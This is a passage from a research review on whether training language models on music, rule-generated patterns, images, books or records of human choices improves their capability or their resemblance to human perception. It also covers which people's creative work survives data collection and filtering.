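The idea goes back to Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on one kind of data, froze its internal weights, and then trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. Any structure the network used to relate Spanish words to one another therefore had to come from the first stage. The table shows average perplexity on Spanish over five runs.

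| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random Spanish words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random Spanish words at their normal frequencies | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Paired symbols, nested like brackets | 171 |
| Paired symbols, not nested | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Training on music beat training on random words drawn at normal Spanish frequencies by 237 points, which means the correct Spanish word was nearly twice as probable. Training on code made it about three and a half times as probable as the random words did, even though there were 9.5 million tokens of code and 23 million of music. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compare music and code only with the random baseline, not with each other, because a token of music and a token of code don't hold the same amount of information.

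The paired symbols help explain the gains. In the version without nesting, the text consists of random words at normal frequencies, with each word repeated a little later. Adding the repetition cut perplexity from 493 to 170, and nesting the pairs brought no further improvement. The model may therefore be learning to look back for an earlier matching item, and applying this to Spanish. A piano piece with a returning theme would also teach this, but so would any other data with repetition.

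### Music, then poetry, then prose

Nomura applied the same idea to transformers and let all the weights keep learning. In the full sequence, the model first trains on piano music until 20 passes in a row bring no improvement. It then gets the English vocabulary and makes three passes through old English poetry from Project Gutenberg. Finally, it makes three passes through a sample of Wikipedia, on which Nomura measures its perplexity. The table gives averages over five runs and lists the amount of music in chunks of 257 tokens, or roughly 64 notes each.

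| Training before Wikipedia | After one pass | After three passes | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 694.1 | 423.0 | |
| Piano music, 12,000 chunks | 512.5 | 373.2 | 11.8% |
| Rule-made music, 36,000 chunks | 499.4 | 371.5 | 12.2% |
| Piano music, 36,000 chunks, then poetry | 415.7 | 349.0 | 17.5% |

The last reduction, from a perplexity of 423.0 to 349.0, is 17.5%, which means the correct token became about 21% more probable. A model with a perplexity of 349 is still a very poor language model. The largest model in the study has only about 400,000 parameters, apparently excluding its English embeddings.

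The model trained on music but not poetry did clearly better than the one with no earlier training, and single runs with larger models showed gains of 16% to 18%. So music seems to help very small models learn English.

### Composers and a short program

The rule-made music came from a simple program that picks a scale, generates a motif of one or two bars and then extends it, without planned harmony or an overall design. At each step it repeats the phrase exactly (40% of the time), shifts it up or down (20%), changes some of its notes (25%) or starts a new phrase (15%). Yet training on its output worked as well as training on music by composers from Bach to Rachmaninoff, with no statistically significant difference.

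Nomura argues that real music is still more efficient, because it reached the same result with a third as much data. Single runs with equal amounts of each provide little support for this.

| Chunks of music | Perplexity after piano music | Perplexity after rule-made music |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 403.9 | 401.5 |
| 12,000 | 366.7 | 383.9 |
| 36,000 | 375.4 | 370.7 |

Piano music did best only at the middle model size. Nomura suggests that the smallest model was too small to benefit from more than 12,000 chunks of real music. That may be right, because larger models did better with 36,000. But Nomura didn't train the larger models on rule-made music, so nobody knows whether human-composed music would work better for them.

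Nomura also reports that the music model directs 89.5% of its attention to tokens more than eight places back, and takes this as a sign that the model tracks long-range structure. But eight tokens is only two notes, and a model that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would direct about 85% of it that far back, on average over a 256-token passage.

### How much comes from the poetry

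The study has no model trained on poetry without music, so it can't show how much music contributes to the best result. Poetry has an advantage because it is in English, and the apparent head start mostly disappears when the poetry counts as English training. After the poetry and one pass through Wikipedia, the model trained on music and poetry had processed about 8,900 batches of English and had a perplexity of 415.7. The model with no earlier training reached 423.0 after three passes, or about 8,500 batches of English.

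Nomura tried to control for the extra training by giving a fresh model five passes through Wikipedia instead of three, which lowered its perplexity to 367.3. The model trained on music and poetry was still 5.0% lower, at 349.0. But the two additional passes closed three quarters of the original gap and brought the fresh model's perplexity below that of the model trained on music alone (373.2).

The training budgets weren't really equal either. Nomura counts about 14,600 batches for the full sequence, the sum of 6,075 batches of poetry and 8,526 of prose. The total seems to leave out the music, although it is included according to the paper's caption. Under the stopping rule, the music stage must have lasted at least 21 passes, or about 40,000 batches if they were the same size. A music batch takes much less computation than a batch of English, because the model has only 160 tokens to choose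 from, but it still takes some. The fresh model also went over one small sample of Wikipedia five times, while the other model trained on the poetry as well. This more varied English could explain the remaining 5%.

In a longer test, Nomura trained the largest models until a further pass improved perplexity by less than 2.5%. Across five runs, models trained on the full sequence ended at an average perplexity of 113.0, compared with 119.7 for fresh models. The gap averaged 5.5% and ranged from 1.5% to 8.9%. Nomura calls this advantage irreducible, but that is too strong, because a model that still improves by 2% with each pass hasn't finished learning. The test also combined music with poetry, so it doesn't show that the benefit of music alone lasts.

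### Rule-made patterns in larger models

Researchers have tested much larger models with patterns that have no human author. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, which are grids where each cell's next state depends on the current states of the cells around it. They generated a new random rule for every sequence, so a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

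Before ordinary training, the researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these grids. In the main comparisons, final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower than without the grids. An opening stage of ordinary text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens. When the researchers reset parts of the model after the grid stage, resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Training on the grids had also produced many more attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) that look for earlier occurrences of the current token.

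The figures for music and the grids aren't comparable, although Nomura describes the effect of music as substantially stronger. Nomura's largest model is a thousandth the size of the smallest one Lee and colleagues trained. It also learned from far less text, and a head start matters more early in training.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also finds that starting with as little as 0.1% to 0.3% rule-generated data improves models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training models of up to 7 billion parameters and continuing some runs to 100 billion tokens of ordinary data. The table shows how different opening training stages changed the average score of 3-billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks.

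| Opening stage | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Matching interleaved brackets | +1.3 points |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 points |
| Ordinary text, same number of steps | +0.2 points |
| Removing repeated items from a list | −7.2 points |

Earlier researchers had proposed that the brackets prepare a model for grammar. But in these larger experiments, scores on a grammar test hardly changed, while the models got better at finding and repeating words from earlier in a passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues think this improvement is why the first two tasks help. Both require the model to find a particular earlier position, whereas removing repeats only requires it to track which items have already appeared.

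The explanation came after the results and depends on a handful of tasks, but it agrees well with the unnested pairs in the Spanish experiment. The benefit also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it fell to about 0.6 points. Music probably gives a model similar practice in looking back at earlier parts of a sequence. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test music, so its value in a model of useful size is still a guess.

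If music helps a language model by giving it practice in using earlier parts of a sequence, it doesn't matter much whether anyone meant anything by the notes. A listener may feel relief when a theme returns, but the model could get the same practice from matching brackets. An improvement in English after training on music is therefore a gain in capability, but not evidence that the model has learned anything about feeling.

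### What listeners expect

To find out whether a model has learned something about how people hear music, researchers need to compare it with listeners. One way is to test expectation, which many psychologists consider central to musical emotion. A model that predicts music gives every continuation a probability, and listeners should find the less likely ones more surprising.

Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio*, trained a transformer on 17,730 recordings of popular music. They used it to calculate surprisal, a measure of how improbable each moment of a song is given what came before, and compared this with scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 20 people listening to songs. Loud passages tend to have high surprisal and also affect the brain directly, so they controlled for changes in loudness. Surprisal still improved predictions of the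 brain recordings (p = 0.025). *Expectation and Acoustic Neural Network Representations Enhance Music Identification from Brain Activity* (2026) finds that surprisal and uncertainty calculated with MusicGen, a music generator, help a program identify which song a person is hearing from their brain activity.

In *MEX*, a later benchmark by Bjare, Kim and colleagues (2026), two audio models' surprise estimates fell when a section of music repeated, as a listener's surprise would. Their surprise and uncertainty estimates also correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of IDyOM, a statistical model of melody that earlier studies had checked against human responses. In the EEG test, a version that ignores some of the fine acoustic detail and responds more to abstract features of the music gave the best predictions.

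These effects are real but small. The best version beat the 2025 model by only 0.0025 on a scale based on the correlation between predicted and actual brain signals. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only three of the eight measures clearly improved the predictions. It is also unclear whether large networks predict listeners' melodic expectations better than IDyOM, which mostly counts short patterns of notes. Similarly, simple statistics about neighbouring words predicted reading times best. The benchmark doesn't yet include listeners' own reports of how surprised they feel, which Bjare and colleagues leave to future work.

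### What listeners feel

In studies of musical emotion, listeners usually rate how energetic and how positive or negative a piece sounds. Researchers score predictions of these ratings by R², which here is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average rating for every song, and negative for predictions worse than that.

Models trained on music pick up information about emotion. Ching and Widmer (2025), in *A Study on the Data Distribution Gap in Music Emotion Recognition*, trained a small network to predict emotion ratings from the internal representations of Jukebox, another music generator. It reached an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a standard set of hand-designed sound measurements. But what the network learned did not always apply to other music. When it was trained on a collection of chart songs and tested on one of classical recordings, or the reverse, R² was −0.62.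 Some of that failure may come from the ratings, which were gathered by different methods for the two collections.

General-purpose models have become better at predicting how people rate the mood of music, without special training. For *GlobalMood* (Lee, Çelen and colleagues, 2025), listeners in five countries rated how well words such as "calm" or "sad" in their own languages fitted 1,180 songs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the listeners' ratings, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.50. The researchers call this human-level because two halves of the listeners in one country agreed with each other about equally well. A model could score higher, however, because averages over about eight listeners are noisy. If the reliability of those averages is about 0.45, a model that predicted the true average exactly could reach a correlation of √0.45,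 or 0.67.

The same study trained CLAP, an open model that links sounds with text, on some of the listeners' ratings. Its correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.31. When the researchers machine-translated the emotion words into English before training, the correlation reached only 0.13. So the improvement seems to depend on the words listeners use for their feelings, not just on training on more songs.

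CLAP did better when the question involved no emotion words, so a model can evidently compare how songs sound without being able to match a song to a feeling. In *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (2026), people judged which of two tracks was more similar to a third, and CLAP's internal representations agreed with the majority about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

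Positive and negative feelings are especially hard to predict. *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Dai, Tan and Yang, 2026) tested two models on 60 Western pop songs, each rated by 40 people. GPT-5 used text, while Qwen3-Omni could process the recordings.

| Model | Energy | Positive or negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.70 | −0.80 |
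| GPT-5, 80 examples | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Omni, no examples | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 10 examples | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Each model received other songs and their ratings as examples, along with a first guess from a small network trained on music ratings. That network alone scored only 0.11 for positive or negative feeling, so the larger models added a good deal. Some of the improvement may come from learning how people use the rating scale, because a model can rank songs sensibly and still have a negative R² if its ratings are consistently too high or too low.

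None of these studies trained matched models with and without music, so they can't show that training on more recorded music makes a general-purpose model reflect listeners more faithfully. The last study gives some reason to doubt it, because GPT-5 predicted listeners' feelings best without any audio, using the lyrics and a written description of each song's mood, energy and melody. But another model had to process the audio to write those descriptions.

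## Whether images, sound and film make a model's concepts more like people's

GPT-5 predicted listeners' feelings without any audio, so text evidently contains a lot of information about how people respond to music. But mood ratings are only one kind of test, and a model that has read about lemons in a million recipes could still relate them to limes, tennis balls and cough medicine differently from someone who has squeezed and tasted one. Researchers have therefore compared how people and models organise whole sets of concepts, and asked whether training on images or sound makes models organise them more as people do.

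### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis turns comparisons like the earlier one of a violin, a cello and a spade into a single score. Suppose people and two models rate, from 0 to 10, how similar the objects in each of three pairs are.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin and cello | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Violin and spade | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cello and spade | 1 | 4 | 7 |

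The score is the correlation between two columns, calculated from how far each rating lies from its column's average:

r = Σ(human deviation × model deviation) / √(Σ human deviation² × Σ model deviation²)

People's ratings average 4, so their deviations are 5, −2 and −3. Model A's ratings average 5, with deviations of 3, −2 and −1. The correlation is therefore:

r = (15 + 4 + 3) / √(38 × 14) = 22 / 23.1 = 0.95

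Model B's similarity ratings depend mainly on length, so it rates a cello as more like a spade than like a violin. Its ratings have a correlation of −0.92 with people's. Some researchers correlate only the order of the pairs, which would lower Model A's score to 0.5 because it ranks the last two pairs in the opposite order from people.

Three pairs are far too few for a real test, but a set of n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 48 objects give 1,128.

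### Words rated by four models

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 English words, using nearly the same instructions that people had received in two earlier surveys. Seven of the ratings cover general qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine, six cover the senses, and five cover movements of the body. For "flower", the models rated how much people experience it by smelling and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. Newer models have since replaced all four.

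The researchers first checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person would. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's agreement was not reliably lower than another person's.

| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

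Only GPT-4 had any successes on the senses or movement. The two OpenAI models' representational similarity to people was also about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general qualities, and 0.21 lower for movement. The two Google models' similarity was more than 0.2 lower for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that similarity is lower for movement because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

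To find out whether images explained GPT-4's lead, they measured how closely each kind of rating tracks people's visual ratings. Concreteness tracks them closely, for example, and taste hardly at all. If images help, a model trained on them should gain most on the ratings closest to vision, and they found that pattern. Closeness to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, although none of the models had a sense of touch.

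The pattern fits the visual explanation, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways besides its training on images. For taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Images are unlikely to have caused this improvement, because people's ratings for taste and vision are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01). Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model that handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so more or better text can apparently produce much of the same improvement.

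### Odd one out among 1,854 objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used choices instead of ratings, asking models to pick the odd one out of three objects. Picking the spade from a violin, a cello and a spade, for example, implies that the violin and the cello are the most similar pair. The 1,854 objects allow more than a billion triplets, so the researchers used the 4.7 million for which they already had human choices.

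GPT-3.5 read the name and a short definition of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs, as the human participants had. The researchers then used a program to describe each object with 66 numbers, or dimensions, that together reproduced the choices. Many of the dimensions had a plain meaning, such as "related to food" or "round".

| Measure | GPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (photographs) |
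|---|---|---|
| Dimensions with a close human counterpart | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Objects sorted into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Similarity to brain activity, as a share of the human dimensions' score | about 60% | about 85% |

The model given pictures had more humanlike dimensions than the text model, and its dimensions more closely matched the brain activity of people viewing photographs. But the text model was better at sorting objects into categories such as animals and vehicles. Dimensions based on human choices scored 87.1% on that task. They also included red and black, while neither model had a dimension for a colour such as these.

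The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images, because Gemini also received pictures during the test. GPT-3.5 had to judge from a definition, which might not mention an object's colour. Du and colleagues note that describing the particular picture to a text model brings its choices closer to people's. Some of Gemini's advantage therefore probably came from the pictures it received during the test.

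How closely a model matches people also depends on how researchers extract its similarities. For Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model, similarities based on its choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for similarities calculated directly from its internal numbers for the images.

At best, the two studies show that pictures help make a model's concepts more like people's, and neither is evidence about art. Du and colleagues tested everyday objects in ordinary photographs, and Gemini's developers describe its visual training data as natural images, charts, screenshots, documents and videos. Ren and colleagues removed paintings from the training data of an image generator, but nobody has repeated these comparisons with paintings removed.

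*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned purely from predicting text closely match human judgments and brain activity. The gap between models and people may be larger for abstract concepts, where photographs help less. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and found that 21 models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they tie abstract concepts to the senses, the body and feelings. The models differed even though they had presumably trained on plenty of novels and poems, which often connect words such as "grief" with bodily sensations.

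### Small models with pictures

The BabyLM challenge gives a more controlled test, because teams train language models on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child hears by the age of 13. In 2024 the organisers added a multimodal track and offered a dataset in which half the words were captions for 2.9 million images. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that no entry in this track beat the organisers' baseline models.

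Those baselines were multimodal too, so the result shows only that the teams found no better way to use the pictures. The captions also replaced other text. The text-only dataset had 26 million words of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles, and the multimodal one had half as much of each. Captions seldom contain dialogue or a plot, so a model trained on this mixture gets pictures but fewer stories.

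Bylinina (2026) writes in *Augustinian BabyLM* that multimodal training sometimes harms a small model's performance on language. One attempted remedy is to combine a multimodal model's parameters with those of a text-only model, as in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025). Bylinina also describes BabyLM's multimodal track as abandoned. The fourth edition introduced a multilingual track instead, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

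Bylinina tried to add visual information without reducing the amount of training text. A language model's word embeddings normally start as random numbers. For words that label parts of photographs, such as "banana", Bylinina instead used an image model to calculate the starting embeddings from those parts. Training then continued on about 10 million words of text, with no more pictures.

Across nine versions, the head start raised scores by an average of 1.3 points on a test of what objects are like, but made no consistent difference to grammar. In a second test, the model had to prefer a sentence such as "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green", and the head start added between 2.2 and 2.9 points in three pairs of runs. But the words with pictures were mostly common ones. After Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, pairs of nouns with and without pictures improved about equally, by 1.2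 and 1.0 points. So the pictures helped the model, but perhaps not by teaching it about the particular things they showed.

The challenge also includes a score for how humanlike a model is. Bylinina's basic model scored 0.61 and the version with the visual head start scored 7.74. Most of the increase came from a component based on the age at which people learn words, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's concepts became more humanlike in general.

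Larger models can apparently learn from both text and images without much conflict. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) finds that visual data hardly affects a model's performance on text, while text improves its performance on images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the researchers kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Visual understanding improved with every addition, though the models with more text also had more training in total.

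In these experiments, text helps vision more than vision helps text, but pictures would need to help in the second way to improve a model's grasp of people. The tests also measure capability, such as answering questions about an image correctly, so a model could improve on all of them without organising its concepts any more like a person does.

### A chapter of Harry Potter in the scanner

Creative works can enter brain research as training data or as test material. A developer can train a model on novels, or a researcher can have people read a novel in a scanner and check how well a model predicts their brain activity. Only the first tests whether novels are good training data, though the second is often mistaken for such a test.

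Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, compared four language models with versions trained further on BookSum, a collection of book chapters paired with human-written summaries. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a brain scanner, one word every half second. For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict a reader's brain activity from the model's internal representation of the words. They then used the program's predictions to identify which of two 40-second stretches the person had been reading. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

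All four models improved after training on BookSum. With 500 words of context, their best layers reached about 60% accuracy. One reader's brain activity predicts another's with about 61% accuracy on the same test, so there was little room for improvement. The gains were larger when the text mentioned a character than when it described an emotion or a movement. They also appeared only when the models received at least 20 words of context, which suggests the models had become better at using the story so far.

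Aw and Toneva conclude that the models had gained a deeper understanding of narrative. Three of the four did not get better at predicting the words of the chapter, so a general improvement in prediction can't be the whole explanation. Training one of the models to summarise news articles did not make it match the brain recordings any better, so learning to summarise was not enough on its own.

In the news comparison, the articles averaged 766 words and the book chapters more than 5,000, so training on long texts could explain the difference. A fairer control would use long nonfiction with summaries of the same length.

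The researchers also trained all four models to predict the text in BookSum without summarising it. This worked as well as summarising for two models and less well for the other two. More training on novels may therefore be enough for some models. Where summaries did help, part of the benefit may have come from literary criticism, since BookSum takes many of them from study guides such as SparkNotes. These results are still the most direct evidence so far that training on books brings a model's representations closer to those of readers, but the models are small and old, and all of the readers read the same chapter.

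### Predicting responses to films

The Algonauts 2025 contest used films only as the test. According to *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), the organisers wanted models that predict brain responses to films unlike those in the training data. Four people watched nearly 80 hours of material in a scanner. Teams received the brain recordings for about 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and for four feature films, including *The Bourne Supremacy* and *Hidden Figures*. They then had to predict responses to other films, including a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

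The score was the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, averaged over 1,000 regions and all four viewers (*Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, 2025). Scotti and Tripathy, whose team came fourth, give the top four scores as 0.215, 0.210, 0.209 and 0.209 (*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, 2025). These are low, but scans from a single viewing are noisy, and one team's predictions reached 0.63 in the region they matched best.

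Every leading team combined models of vision, sound and language. The combination helped most in brain regions that integrate the senses, so predicting how a brain responds to a film takes more than the script. Each team used models that were already trained and used the scans only to learn how to convert the models' output into brain activity, so the 65 hours of film and television did not change the models themselves.

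The winners, from Meta, joined the outputs of separate models for text, sound and video rather than using models trained on several media together. The contest is good evidence that several media carry useful information about a viewer's response, but it doesn't show that training on films makes a model more humanlike.

### Clues in a party game

*Dixit* is a parlour game about interpreting pictures. The storyteller chooses a surreal picture from a hand of cards and gives a clue. The other players add cards of their own, then guess which card the clue was for. The storyteller scores only if some players guess correctly and others don't, so a good clue has to be somewhat ambiguous.

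*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* compares clues that people wrote in online games between 2012 and 2021 with clues that models wrote for the same cards. For a picture of a cloaked woman in a winter scene, a human player wrote "Let it go", after the song from *Frozen*, and three of the four guessers found the card. Gemma 3 wrote "Lost in wintry contemplation" and GLM-4.6V wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak".

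Five raters scored 78 human clues and 72 model clues without knowing which were which.

| Rating, from 1 to 3 | Human clues | Model clues |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge needed | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Specificity (2 is ideal) | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| Literalness | 1.55 | 2.21 |
| Figurativeness | 2.37 | 1.94 |

The model clues came from only two models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Both models' clues needed almost no cultural knowledge, scoring close to the minimum. Only Qwen 3.5's clues were too specific, averaging 2.75 for specificity, while Gemma 3's average of 2.01 was statistically indistinguishable from the human score.

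The five raters were authors of the study. They agreed closely, but they had discussed the first 15 clues together, and the team had designed the cultural scale after noticing informally that people used references and models didn't. One rater also looked up possible references with Google and Gemini, so that scores wouldn't depend on which films the raters knew. Blind rating protects against favouritism only if the raters can't recognise a model's style, and a clue like "A woman in a long blue cloak" is fairly easy to recognise as a model's.

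The researchers then had two small Gemini models rate 4,200 clues from six open-weight models of 9 to 35 billion parameters. On the 150 clues that people had rated, the Gemini ratings matched the panel's average about as well as a single human rater's did. When the prompt gave only the rules and a length limit, the share of clues rated too specific ranged from 28% for Gemma 3 to 93% for GLM-4.6V, compared with 2% of human clues for the same cards. All six models improved when told in a longer prompt to consider how other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative or abstract language, and Gemma 3 then did about as well as people.

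The longer prompt made no reliable difference to cultural references. Only 3.9% of the models' clues needed cultural knowledge, compared with 43% of the human ones. The models did differ from one another in the length, grammar and wording of their clues.

Human players had an advantage because they chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind. A player whose card brought *Frozen* to mind could play it, while each model had to write three to six words about whatever card it received. But the models received the same cards the people had chosen, and for 43% of those cards somebody had found a usable reference. The players' freedom to choose probably explains some of the gap, but hardly all of a gap this large.

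The six models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers expect more capable models to succeed at the current game, since Gemma 3 came close, and suggest making it harder for them. Size made little difference to the ranking among the six, but that is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Why the models leave out references

Missing data is unlikely to explain the results for the best-known references, because any large collection of web text mentions *Frozen* many thousands of times. The Gemini raters also agreed well with people about which clues needed cultural knowledge, so at least those models could often recognise a reference in someone else's clue.

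The problem may come from how training connects pictures with words. Multimodal models usually learn from captions, which typically describe what the picture shows. A model could have learned the song from text and still have learned to respond to pictures by describing them. If so, training on more films and novels would help little, but training on records of what people say when a picture reminds them of something might help a lot.

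Post-training could have a similar effect, because rewarding clear and complete answers also discourages hints. The study can't test this without comparing the models with versions that have had no post-training.

The prompts may also be partly responsible. The longer one encouraged allusion by calling for figurative or abstract language, but as described, it didn't explicitly call for a film, book or song. It also called for words that could fit several cards, which favours vague phrases such as "The heart of winter" over titles. The models also had no information about the other players, and people usually choose a reference with a particular audience in mind.

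Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. They could first ask the same models for a clue that refers to a well-known work. If the references were good, the models already had the knowledge but didn't use it by default. If they were poor, the researchers could fine-tune a model on some of the 116,226 rounds in the collection of human games and test it on cards it hadn't seen. About a quarter of the rounds include the storyteller's explanation of the clue, which would show the model how a player got from the picture to the reference.

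### Learning from records of human choices

A developer who wants a model to resemble people can also train it directly on what people do instead of on art. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. A typical record might show which of two gambles a person took after a series of losses. The model learned to predict the next choice much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

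*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), although critical of the project, describes Centaur as remarkably good at predicting human behaviour. Centaur's internal representations also appeared to become more closely aligned with human behaviour during training. This training is a much more direct route to fidelity than adding novels to pretraining and hoping that they affect the model's choices. It also supplies graded human judgments, the kind of data that Wu and colleagues suspect current training lacks.

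Researchers disagree about what such predictions show. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition because they think a model that reproduces behaviour so well probably shares something with the way people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises theoretical concerns about that interpretation. A model can predict a choice correctly by a method that no person uses, just as someone can forecast the tides from old tables without knowing about the moon. Comparisons between models and brains have the same weakness, since a simple program can often convert one system's numbers into the other's even when the two work differently.

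Records of choices also cover a narrower part of life than literature does. They show that someone took the safe gamble, but usually not that they were thinking of a father who had lost the family's savings. A novelist can supply that thought, though only for an invented person. Training on choices and training on novels might therefore make a model resemble people in different ways. Choices might help most on CogGym's questions about blame, and novels on questions about motives.

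No one has fairly compared the fiction Llama was trained on with the experiments Centaur was fine-tuned on. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of Llama on Psych-101 and another on the same number of tokens of fiction, then test both copies on new experiments and on passages from unpublished stories. A third copy, trained on half of each, would show whether the two kinds of data complement each other.

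## Whose creative work is in the data

Training on novels and songs can only teach a model about the people whose work reaches the training data, and most people who have told stories or sung songs have no work in it. Work is lost at many points, starting with people who lack the means to publish and ending with the automatic filters that remove text and recordings from the data. Researchers have measured some of these losses much better than others.

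### From a life to a training file

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write like people of 1831 to 1930, and warns that published writing disproportionately records elite experience. It would be very hard to assemble the evidence needed to test whether a model represents people picked at random from the streets of 1850. The web makes publishing easier, but *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, have no internet access.

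Only some of the work people produced survives. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that survival, digitization and the choice of classics affect which texts are available, and they ask researchers to document these influences. Nobody can count the songs and letters that have disappeared, so there is no reliable figure for this loss.

Digitization is easier to measure. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's libraries supplied 97.7% of them, so a model trained on this collection learns mostly from what one university acquired and kept. Records from the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence, supplied 0.07%.

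Scanning errors then make the remaining texts less useful for training. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Models therefore learn more per page from books that people have transcribed by hand, which are probably the famous ones.

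The losses are greater in most other languages. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a standard annotated collection of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about a million words, enough to train a model of only about a hundred thousand parameters. The Wieszcz-XIX project assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Levine and colleagues already had 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and estimate that they can find well over a trillion.

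Copyright determines which years' works a developer can use freely. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States. Underwood and colleagues note that the supply of text for training peaks in the century before that date. A developer who relies on free books therefore gets many from the 1920s and very few from the 1990s.

### Which web pages the filters remove

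*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose web pages the usual filters remove. The researchers collected the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites, which often give the owner's occupation and location. They then took another page from each site and ran six filters that judge quality and four that judge whether a page is in English.

Several quality filters favoured pages about the arts. One filter scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and its top-scoring tenth of all pages included 25% of those from sites about film production and 21% of those from sites about music or art galleries. A filter trained partly on books kept 24% of the pages from sites about writing.

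A set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 38% of illustrators' pages and 42% of jewellery designers' pages, but only 16% of counsellors'. An illustrator's page may be mostly pictures with a few words around them, which a text filter treats as poor writing. Like the educational filter discussed earlier, these filters seem to keep writing about art more often than art itself.

The English filters disproportionately removed pages associated with Asia. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. All the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Lucy and colleagues found that names of people, products and places can cause the filters to make mistakes, and that some pages also contain text in another language. A filter could remove a Taipei gallery's page because it describes the paintings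 in Chinese as well as English. Pages associated with Asia still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

These figures probably understate the total loss, because the researchers tested each filter separately, while developers usually apply several in a row. The study also left out pages written entirely in other languages.

### Photographs with English captions

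Many image collections also keep only pictures with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect by training models to match photographs with text. Three models used only pictures with English captions, and three used pictures with captions in any language, machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, and the three runs of each kind were meant to allow for chance.

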